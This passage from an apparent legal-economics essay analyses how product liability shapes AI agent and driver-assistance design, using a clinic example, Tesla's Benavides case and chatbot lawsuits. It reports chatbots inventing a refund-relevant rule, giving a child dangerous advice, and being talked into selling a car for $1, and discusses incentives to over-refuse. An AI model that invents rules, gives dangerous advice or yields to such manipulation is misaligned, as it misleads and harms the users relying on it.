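A plaintiff who can't identify what went wrong may be able to rely on the malfunction inference. Florida's version comes from Cassisi v. Maytag, a 1981 appeals decision. If a product malfunctions during normal use and injures someone, the jury may infer that it was defective when the maker sold it.

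Robert Hetsler suffered severe burns and lost his hands when his modified Mustang exploded in 2017. Experts never established the cause, but the inference helped him win a $103 million verdict against Ford. A Florida appeals court upheld the verdict on 31 July 2026, according to Claims Journal's *Product-Defect Presumption Lives On* (2026). Ford had argued that Florida courts had extended Cassisi too far.

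The ruling has little direct bearing on AI. The court declined to decide whether the trial judge was right to apply the inference. It ruled against Ford because the company's arguments were inadequate and, in the judges' view, misleading, and because Ford offered no standard for limiting the doctrine. The inference therefore remains available in Florida, but its limits are still unclear, and Ford may ask the state's supreme court to review the case.

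One of Ford's arguments might even have helped people injured by AI agents. Ford suggested that the inference should apply only to products that operate themselves, such as washing machines. An agent that fills in and sends forms unattended is more like a washing machine than a car in that respect.

If the clinic's patient had to show normal use, the parties would again dispute whether the agent was doing office work or clinical work. The patient would also need to rule out a mistake in the clinic's own records.

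The inference works best when an agent fails at a task it was meant for. When an office agent fails this way, it mostly causes financial losses rather than injuries, and tort law usually does not cover purely financial losses.

### Financial losses

Under the economic-loss rule, product liability law covers injuries to people and damage to property other than the product itself, but leaves purely financial losses to contract law. In East River Steamship v. Transamerica Delaval (1986), turbines failed on several oil tankers, and the companies chartering the ships sued the manufacturer for repair costs and lost income. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the product liability claims because the turbines had damaged only themselves and commercial buyers can protect themselves through warranties, price and insurance. East River was a maritime case, but most states have a similar rule. Florida's supreme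 court limited its version to product liability cases in 2013, so the rule still applies there to claims that an AI agent was defective.

If the clinic's agent buys 500 printers instead of five, pays the wrong supplier or misses a filing deadline, the clinic therefore has to rely mainly on its contract with the developer, which may limit the developer's liability to a year's fees. A clinic that pays $200 a month and loses $60,000 could recover only $2,400. A supplier that loses a sale because of the agent's mistake is usually worse off, since it has no such contract and seldom has a tort claim.

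Deleted data is a harder case. The clinic's files existed before it subscribed, so it can argue they are other property that the product destroyed. The developer will reply that data is not tangible property, and that a business giving an agent access to its files can protect itself with backups and a better contract. American courts have not settled this question for AI agents.

The result changes if the same mistake injures someone. Suppose the agent deletes the record of a patient's penicillin allergy and a doctor then prescribes penicillin. The patient can seek compensation for medical bills and lost wages, because those losses result from a physical injury. The clinic still can't use product liability law to recover the income it loses while it restores its records.

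The European directive covers the destruction or corruption of data unless the data is used for professional purposes. For example, a family could claim the cost of recovering photographs that its agent erased, but a clinic could not claim for lost appointment records.

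## How liability changes what developers build

In the clinic example, the prescription check would prevent $10.5 million of harm a year, but a developer that left it out would pay for only a small part of that harm. In the economic theory of liability, a firm keeps spending on safety until the next dollar would save it less than a dollar in expected damages and legal fees. A firm that had to pay for all the harm its product caused would therefore take every precaution worth its cost. In practice, many injured people never sue, and those who do may collect from someone other than the developer.

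### The developer's own calculation

Suppose only one injury in five leads to a paid claim, because most patients never learn that an AI agent sent their order or can't find a lawyer to take the case. Suppose also that juries put a third of the fault on the developer, in a state where each defendant pays only its own share. The check would then save the developer

0.2 × ⅓ × $10.5 million = $0.7 million a year.

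The check costs $7 million. A developer that cared only about money would leave it out, even though a jury would be right to call the agent defective without it.

The developer might not bear the full $7 million either. Building and running the check costs $3 million. The other $4 million is the value of ordinary work that the check wrongly blocks, and the developer loses money on that only if customers leave or insist on a lower price. The check is therefore worth building for the developer only if it saves more than the developer's share of the cost, which is between $3 million and $7 million.

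Different legal rules produce very different savings. The table uses the earlier figure of $1.5 million per injury and, for joint liability, a clinic that can pay only $300,000.

| Injuries that lead to a paid claim | What the developer pays per claim | Yearly saving from the check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One in five | Its third, $0.5 million | $0.7 million |
| One in five | $1.2 million, under joint liability | $1.68 million |
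| One in five | $2 million, its third plus punitive damages of three times that | $2.8 million |
| One in two | Its third, $0.5 million | $1.75 million |
| One in two | $1.2 million, under joint liability | $4.2 million |
| All | The full $1.5 million | $10.5 million |

No single change would cover even the $3 million. Joint liability combined with a higher claim rate would cover it, but only full payment for every injury would cover the whole $7 million.

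These figures probably understate the saving a little. If nobody can tell which injuries the check would have stopped, all ten patients can argue that it probably would have protected them, since it stops seven errors in ten. Adopting the check would then remove all ten potential claims and save $1 million instead of $0.7 million. The developer would also save on legal fees.

Herbosch describes the developer as usually the "least cost avoider", the party that can reduce the risk most cheaply, because it controls the training, design and safeguards. A jury that assigns two-thirds of the blame to the clinic may be right about who behaved worse, but it leaves most of the financial pressure on the party less able to fix the agent.

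### Multiplying damages when injurers escape

If an injurer pays for only one injury in five, a court could restore its incentive to take care by making it pay five times the harm in that one case. In *Punitive Damages*, Polinsky and Shavell (1998) argue that, for deterrence, courts should award punitive damages if the injurer had a significant chance of escaping liability, and ordinarily not otherwise.

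Total damages for the clinic's patient would be $7.5 million, with $1.5 million in compensation and $6 million in punitive damages. If 1.4 of the seven preventable injuries each year led to paid claims, the developer would expect to save $10.5 million a year by adding the check, which equals the harm the check prevents. This assumes that the developer pays the whole award. If it paid only a third, it would save $3.5 million, even with total damages set at five times compensation.

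American courts award punitive damages for reprehensible conduct, not to offset the chance that an injurer escapes liability. Polinsky and Shavell say that this emphasis, like courts' focus on a defendant's wealth, is in tension with deterrence. On their theory, a developer that made an honest mistake but was likely to escape liability should pay punitive damages, while one that behaved outrageously but was certain to be held liable ordinarily should not. Calandrillo (2012) would likewise award punitive damages even when the defendant's behavior was not egregious, and would abolish the Supreme Court's rough ceiling of ten times compensatory damages, since an injurer that escapes liability 19 times in 20 would need a multiplier of 20.

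The dispute over Florida's cap in Benavides greatly affects how much the check could save the clinic's developer. If the cap is three times the defendant's own share of the compensation, as Tesla contends, the developer could owe at most $2 million per claim. On the plaintiffs' reading, the cap is three times the full $1.5 million in compensation, so the developer could owe $5 million per claim, and the check would save it up to $7 million a year, exactly what the check costs.

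Tesla's total liability of about $243 million is 5.7 times its share of the compensation. Under the multiplier theory, that would be about right if a company in Tesla's position paid for roughly one such crash in six, but nobody knows the real rate. The crash data that Tesla said did not exist is also somewhat relevant under the theory, because withholding evidence improves a company's chance of escaping liability. Bloom ruled that evidence irrelevant to punitive damages.

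The multiplier would be hard to apply because a court would have to estimate how many injuries never led to a claim, and nobody has counted those. It could also raise the claim rate, since more lawyers would look for injured patients if a claim became worth $7.5 million. If the rate doubled to two in five while courts kept multiplying by five, the developer would pay twice the harm it caused. Polinsky and Shavell add that punitive damages against a corporation often fall on shareholders and customers and do little to punish the employees responsible.

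### Pressure from customers

Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, argue that market forces and regulation already give firms much of the incentive to make widely sold products safer, even if nobody sues. If buyers know that a $25 guard on a chainsaw will save them $100 in accident losses, they will pay for the guard, and the manufacturer will include it.

Buyers can also punish a company harshly. Tylenol's market share fell from 35 percent to 5 percent in 1982, after seven people died from contaminated capsules. Audi's American sales fell from 74,000 cars in 1985 to about 23,000 three years later, after reports that its cars accelerated by themselves. A government study attributed the acceleration to driver error, which suggests that buyers can punish a company for a defect its product may not have had.

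AI companies have felt this pressure too. In *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, Haykel (2025) describes how the customer-service chatbot for Cursor, a coding tool, invented a rule limiting each subscription to one device. Many customers canceled, and the chief executive apologized, issued refunds and promised to label AI-generated replies.

But Polinsky and Shavell expect a weak market response when injuries are infrequent, hard to trace to the product or slow to appear. The injury to the clinic's patient is infrequent and hard to trace, though perhaps not slow to appear. The customer is also the clinic, not the patient, and a clinic that saves hours of work may keep its subscription after hearing about a wrong dose somewhere else, especially if it expects its own insurer to pay for any injury. The market argument therefore applies much better to Cursor's subscribers than to the patient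 or the two people beside the Tahoe.

According to Polinsky and Shavell, it takes more than a dollar in legal expenses, on average, to move a dollar to the victim of a product accident. A lawsuit that wins a patient $1.5 million may use more than that amount of lawyers' and experts' time on both sides. They conclude that product liability is often not worth its cost where markets and regulation are strong, but may be desirable where they are weak. No federal agency tests general-purpose office agents before sale, so by their reasoning these agents are among the products better suited to liability.

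### Evidence from other industries

Several studies have tested whether liability discourages new products. In a 1993 paper, the economists W. Kip Viscusi and Michael Moore compared American manufacturers and found that, at low to moderate levels, higher liability costs went with more research and more new products, presumably because firms were redesigning products to make them safer. At very high levels, higher costs went with less research and fewer new products.

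A case from medicine shows how the reversal can happen. Vitek, a company that made jaw implants, went bankrupt in 1990 after many of its implants failed. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer for the implants. DuPont won most of the cases, but defending them cost far more than the company had earned from the material. Large suppliers stopped selling polymers for permanent implants.

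*When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) compares technologies that did and did not face increased liability risk. The liability of polymer suppliers greatly reduced innovation in medical implants but had no significant effect on patents for the polymers themselves. The suppliers could keep inventing materials for other customers, while the implant makers had lost their source of materials.

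AI has a similar supply chain, in which software firms build medical tools on models they buy from a few large developers. A developer that faced expensive suits over a small medical market might stop selling to those firms, even if it expected to win. Congress dealt with the implant problem in 1998 by shielding suppliers of raw materials and components from most claims if their products met the buyer's specifications. The rule for sound components already gives model developers some protection, but they might have to pay for years of litigation before a court applied it.

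Galasso and Luo's later *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (2026) studied leading medical device firms and found that lawsuits were followed by fewer new products. The decline affected both the sued firms and others making the same type of device. It did not spread to other types of device, and the firms kept patenting at the same pace. They seem to have become more cautious about selling new devices without becoming less inventive.

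Business groups can fairly cite both medical studies, but neither result shows whether patients ended up better or worse off. A decline in new products isn't necessarily a loss, because some of the missing devices might have hurt people.

There is also little evidence that product liability makes products safer. In a 2009 policy brief, Polinsky and Shavell wrote that research had not found a significant improvement in safety from product liability. Studies could have missed an effect, because lawsuits, regulation and bad publicity usually occur together and their effects are hard to separate.

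### What Tesla changed

Tesla's changes to Autopilot show how hard it is to tell whether liability caused a design change. In May 2021, the company began using the cabin camera in some models to detect inattentive drivers. By then it had faced years of fatal crashes, press criticism and several lawsuits, and federal regulators opened an inquiry three months later. The lawsuits could have prompted the change, but so could the crashes, the criticism, the prospect of an inquiry or Tesla's own engineers.

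The cause of the December 2023 recall is much clearer. Tesla said it filed the recall to resolve the regulators' inquiry, and it had won its second jury trial in a row less than two months earlier. Tesla stopped selling Autopilot as a separate product five months after the Benavides verdict, but a California advertising case and the company's subscription business explain that decision better.

There is no sign that the verdict has produced the road restriction the plaintiffs wanted. Since August 2025, Tesla has appealed the verdict and settled other cases. The lack of a restriction doesn't prove that the verdict had no effect, because a company with a pending appeal has a reason to avoid changes that look like an admission, even though evidence rules limit how plaintiffs can use them.

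Tesla owes more than twice as much in Benavides as the maximum federal penalty for a related series of vehicle safety violations, which is $105 million according to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce. But a regulator can get two million cars changed at once, while a jury can only award money and leave the company to decide whether changing the product is cheaper than paying damages.

### What Character.AI and OpenAI changed

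The chatbot companies reacted faster. When Megan Garcia sued in October 2024, Character.AI announced new protections for minors, a stronger reminder that its characters were not real people, and a pop-up that directed users to a suicide prevention line when they typed certain phrases. After another suit that December, it announced a separate model for teenagers. In November 2025, it stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with its characters.

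The suits very likely influenced the timing of the early changes, if not their content, because the changes came so soon afterward. Their influence on the ban on open-ended chats is less clear. By then Garcia had survived a motion to dismiss, but the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, was also investigating the company, and California had just passed a law on companion chatbots. Character.AI cited recent news reports and questions from regulators as reasons for the ban.

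OpenAI's response to Raine followed a similar pattern. On the day Adam Raine's parents sued in August 2025, the company acknowledged that its safeguards could become less reliable in long conversations. The Federal Trade Commission then sent it questions in the same investigation, and OpenAI introduced parental controls about five weeks after the suit.

Neither company had lost a trial, so past damages can't explain the changes. They may have feared future awards, but the suits also gave reporters and politicians detailed accounts of what the chatbots had said. Ramakrishnan cites empirical work finding that the reputational harm from litigation deters companies more than the money they lose. If that is true of AI developers, the $0.7 million figure leaves out much of the harm a lawsuit would do to them.

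Publicity can lead a developer to change a product even without an injury or a lawsuit. In 2021, Amazon's Alexa told a child to touch a penny to the exposed prongs of a half-inserted plug. After news outlets reported this, Amazon quickly updated the software to block similar answers, according to Haykel. But reporters prefer vivid stories, and a wrong number on a refill form is unlikely to get the same attention unless someone dies and a lawyer discovers that the error was the cause.

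### Cheaper ways to reduce liability

A developer can also lower its expected payments without preventing any injuries. In the clinic example, the developer's expected liability without the check is about $1 million a year, since two of the ten injuries lead to claims and it pays $0.5 million for each. If a longer and more prominent ban on clinical use persuaded juries to cut the developer's share of the fault from a third to a quarter, it would save $250,000 a year and pay only for some legal drafting, even if clinics kept using the agent as before.

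The U.S. Chamber of Commerce argues in its brief supporting Tesla that if courts require companies to warn about every obvious danger, the warnings will become so bulky that people ignore them all. That is a good reason to doubt the value of more warnings, but it is also a reason to want a safeguard that works even when nobody reads the manual.

Keeping fewer records might be even more profitable. If the developer deleted its logs after a week and the claim rate fell from one in five to one in ten, its expected liability would halve to $500,000. Deleting the logs would save most of what the check would, at almost no cost, but it wouldn't make anyone safer.

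Liability can also discourage testing. Ramakrishnan warns that a company that investigates its product's risks gives plaintiffs evidence that the product can cause harm and that the company knew it. This can lead to punitive damages as well as compensation. The problem is especially serious for frontier AI because much of the expertise is inside the companies that would have to do the testing. A developer might even prefer to release a model's weights, despite the greater risk of misuse, because proving which downloaded model a criminal used is harder than finding the same request in a hosted service's logs.

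Good records can help a defendant too. In its answer to the Raines' lawsuit, OpenAI cited its safety testing to argue that it took reasonable care. Under a negligence standard, or a risk-utility test that resembles one, a developer that tests and then fixes what it finds has a decent defense. Strict liability would remove that defense, so Ramakrishnan doubts that strict liability would solve the problem. A developer is in the worst position if it tests, finds the danger and does nothing, which is roughly what Sam Nelson's parents allege OpenAI did about ChatGPT's advice on drugs.

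Developers may also make their models refuse too many requests. In an example from Ramakrishnan, a user asks a model for code that could injure someone if misused but probably won't. A developer that would be strictly liable for any misuse has a strong incentive to make the model refuse, although most people who ask have harmless and useful purposes. The developer would pay for the rare injury but receive only a small part of the benefit from the other requests. General government subsidies for AI wouldn't change this incentive, because the developer would receive the same amount whether or not the model answered.

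Customers limit over-blocking to some extent, since they can switch to a rival. An office agent that refused every document mentioning medicine would quickly lose the drug wholesaler's business. The pressure is weaker for uses that bring little revenue and a lot of legal risk, such as a free chatbot's conversations with distressed teenagers. Refusing to talk to them at all might be the cheapest policy for the company, even though it would be bad for some of them.

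### Whether useful features will disappear

The business groups in Benavides predict that companies will respond more drastically, by abandoning safety features, because each new one gives plaintiffs another chance to argue that it should have been better. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce calls this an "innovation tax" and says it will make new products scarcer and more expensive.

The clinic figures suggest that the tax would often be small. The agent performs 100 million tasks a year and saves its customers $2 billion, or about $20 a task. Even if the developer paid for all $15 million of the harm, the cost would be 15 cents a task. The developer would be very unlikely to withdraw the agent, but might well stop it from handling refills, as the patient's lawyers want.

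Unpredictable awards are a stronger reason than average cost to expect liability to discourage development. A small developer might survive paying $1 million a year but not a single award of $200 million, and it can't know in advance which it will face. This fits Viscusi and Moore's finding that only very high liability costs reduced innovation.

Tesla dropped Autopilot but steered customers towards Full Self-Driving, which does more of the driving, so it is not a good example of abandonment so far. A dealership that used a ChatGPT-based chatbot did withdraw a feature after users persuaded the chatbot to agree to sell a Chevrolet Tahoe for $1, but it did so because of embarrassment, not a lawsuit, according to Haykel.

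Herbosch would make exceptions to strict liability for two reasons. First, some tools are imperfect but useful when people apply them properly, such as a diagnostic aid whose error rate the doctor knows. Developers might not release such a tool if they had to pay whenever a doctor relied on it carelessly. Second, early versions may produce public benefits that neither developers nor users can capture, because the technology improves with use. The clinic's patient could accept these reasons in principle and still object to bearing the loss.

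### When nobody can pay

Liability deters a company only up to the amount it can lose. Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, nine months after agreeing to settle *Garcia*, according to Futurism's *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy* (2026). Bankruptcy normally stops lawsuits against a company and leaves injured people to share what remains with its other creditors. A young AI company may have few assets besides its software and its users' data. Its managers have less reason to worry about a claim that will arrive after the money is gone.

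Insurance could fill part of the gap, but insurers have begun to limit their exposure. Since January 2026, Verisk, which writes standard policy forms for much of the American insurance industry, has offered general liability insurers optional wording that excludes injuries arising from generative AI. If the clinic's insurer adopted such an exclusion, the clinic might have even less than $300,000 to pay the patient. More of the cost would then fall on the developer under joint liability, or on the patient under several liability.

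No developer could pay for the largest harms. Ramakrishnan imagines a company worth $5 billion whose model could cause a $200 billion catastrophe. The company can choose among three safety programs. The last two columns below follow from those figures, assuming the company must pay for any catastrophe until its money runs out.

| Safety program | Risk of catastrophe | Expected harm to everyone | Expected loss to the company |
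| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Basic, $10 million | 1% | $2 billion | $50 million |
| Advanced, $50 million | 0.5% | $1 billion | $25 million |
| Comprehensive, $200 million | 0.1% | $200 million | $5 million |

The comprehensive program is the best choice for society because it costs $190 million more than the basic one and prevents $1.8 billion of expected harm. But it reduces the company's own expected loss by only $45 million. The company's total cost, counting both the program's price and its own expected loss, is lowest with the basic program.

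As Ramakrishnan argues, negligence gives a company in this position a better incentive than strict liability, because a company that takes enough care can avoid liability entirely. On these figures, though, that incentive is still too weak. Avoiding liability would save the company $50 million, which might justify the advanced program but not the comprehensive one. A court that applied Hand's formula properly would require the comprehensive program, so the advanced one would not protect the company.

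Liability can worsen a developer's incentives after an accident. A company that expects a ruinous judgment has little left to lose, so it may take bigger risks in the meantime, hoping to earn enough to survive. Ramakrishnan fears that a frontier developer in financial trouble would race ahead even faster.

### Senate Bill 1616

Companies can also reduce their liability by changing the law. The Florida Senate's *SB 1616* (2026), the failed bill on advanced driving systems, would have protected their makers from most claims for negligence, defective design, inadequate warnings and misrepresentation. A plaintiff could have proceeded only with clear and convincing evidence of a known manufacturing defect in the hardware, a violation of a federal safety standard for such systems, operation outside the intended operational design domain, or fraud or intentional concealment of a known danger.

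The exception for operation outside the intended domain would not have saved the main claim in a case like Benavides, because the bill said that operational design domains do not apply to Level 1 or 2 vehicles, and Autopilot was Level 2. Tesla therefore could not have been liable on that ground for letting Autosteer run on Card Sound Road, although the maker of a driverless taxi could have been liable for letting it leave its mapped area. No federal standard confined Level 2 systems to particular roads either, so the plaintiffs would probably have had to prove fraud or concealment.

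The rationale for the distinction is Tesla's argument that a Level 2 driver decides where to use the system. But the distinction would have removed liability where a maker's written limits differ most from the limits its software enforces. An equivalent law for AI might hold specialist medical agents to their stated domain and exempt general-purpose agents because their users choose the task. Developers would then have a reason to sell general-purpose agents to clinics and avoid building anything designed for medicine.

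The bill would also have barred punitive damages for any system that met the state of the art when the company made it. Senator Tom Leek filed it on 9 January 2026, five months after the Benavides verdict, and it never got past the first of its three committees, according to the Florida Senate. Electrek reports that a lobbying firm has since begun representing Tesla specifically on liability for driver assistance, according to state records, and that Leek is tentatively in line to become Senate president after the 2030 elections. A company facing billions of dollars in claims could get a far better return from lobbying for immunity than from investing in any safeguard.

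### Ways to strengthen the incentive

A legislature could require developers, or the businesses that use their agents, to carry insurance, as most states do for drivers. Injured people would then have someone to collect from, and an insurer could charge less for an agent with a prescription check. But premiums would be hard to set. Car insurers have records of millions of crashes, while insurers of agents would have little comparable data, and a new model may behave differently from the last. A flaw in one model can also injure patients of many different customers in the same week, which makes the losses hard to spread. If the insurer charged every developer the same premium, compulsory insurance would pay victims but weaken the incentive to prevent injuries.

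Who has to buy the insurance also matters. If the law required clinics to carry it, the patient in a joint-liability state could collect the clinic's full $1 million share from the clinic's insurer. The developer's cost per claim would fall from $1.2 million to $0.5 million, giving it less reason to add the check.

A safe harbor would protect a developer from liability if it met a specified standard. Haykel describes a version in which companies receive immunity in exchange for outside audits and public disclosure. This would make testing less risky for the company and give it a predictable target. But a developer that met the standard would have no legal reason to do better, and AI standards go out of date quickly. In Benavides, for example, Tesla had followed the industry guidance of the time, so a safe harbor based on that guidance would have ended the case.

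A weaker version would presume that the developer's design was safe but let the patient rebut that presumption. Florida already does this for products that comply with relevant government safety rules. Letting patients rebut the presumption would keep some pressure on developers to fix dangers the standard had missed, though developers would complain that they still couldn't predict how a case would turn out.

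A no-fault fund would pay injured people regardless of who was to blame. The United States has compensated people this way for certain vaccine injuries since the 1980s, using a tax on each dose. Ramakrishnan cites research that credits the program's protection of manufacturers with reviving vaccine development. The patient would receive money sooner and spend less on lawyers. But a developer that paid the same tax with or without a prescription check would have no financial reason to add one. Vaccines also have a short list of known side effects, while the ways an agent can injure people are nearly as varied as its uses.

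Courts could instead relax the rules on causation. Herbosch suggests borrowing "loss of chance" from medical malpractice law, which awards part of the damages when a doctor's mistake reduced a patient's chance of recovery. This would encourage precautions that prevent only a minority of injuries. Under the ordinary rule, the developer in the clinic example owes nothing for leaving out the $200,000 warning, because the warning would have prevented only one injury in ten. With loss of chance, each injured patient could claim 10 percent of $1.5 million, or $150,000.

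If all ten patients claimed and the developer paid in full, the total would be $1.5 million, equal to the harm the warning prevents. If one in five claimed and the developer paid a one-third share, the total would be $100,000, still less than the warning costs. Courts would also be awarding damages to nine patients whom the warning would not have helped, based on a percentage that experts could dispute indefinitely.

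Some of Ramakrishnan's proposals target companies that avoid learning about their risks. A developer that injured someone would pay extra damages if it had not looked for and disclosed such injuries, or had not hired independent evaluators. After a catastrophe, its directors and officers could be personally liable for failing to hire those evaluators. Personal liability would still deter people whose company had nothing left to lose, but it might also drive cautious executives away and leave the job to less cautious ones. Ramakrishnan doubts that any such change would be enough, and concludes that the law must require frontier developers to investigate and reduce their risks before anyone is hurt, with outsiders checking the work.

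The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also says that regulators and engineers, not juries, should oversee reasonable design choices. Giving up jury oversight would be fair if regulators had the power and the will to require safeguards, but Tesla's 2023 recall did not restrict the roads where drivers could use Autosteer. Senate Bill 1616 would have taken most design claims away from juries without giving any regulator new power to replace those claims.
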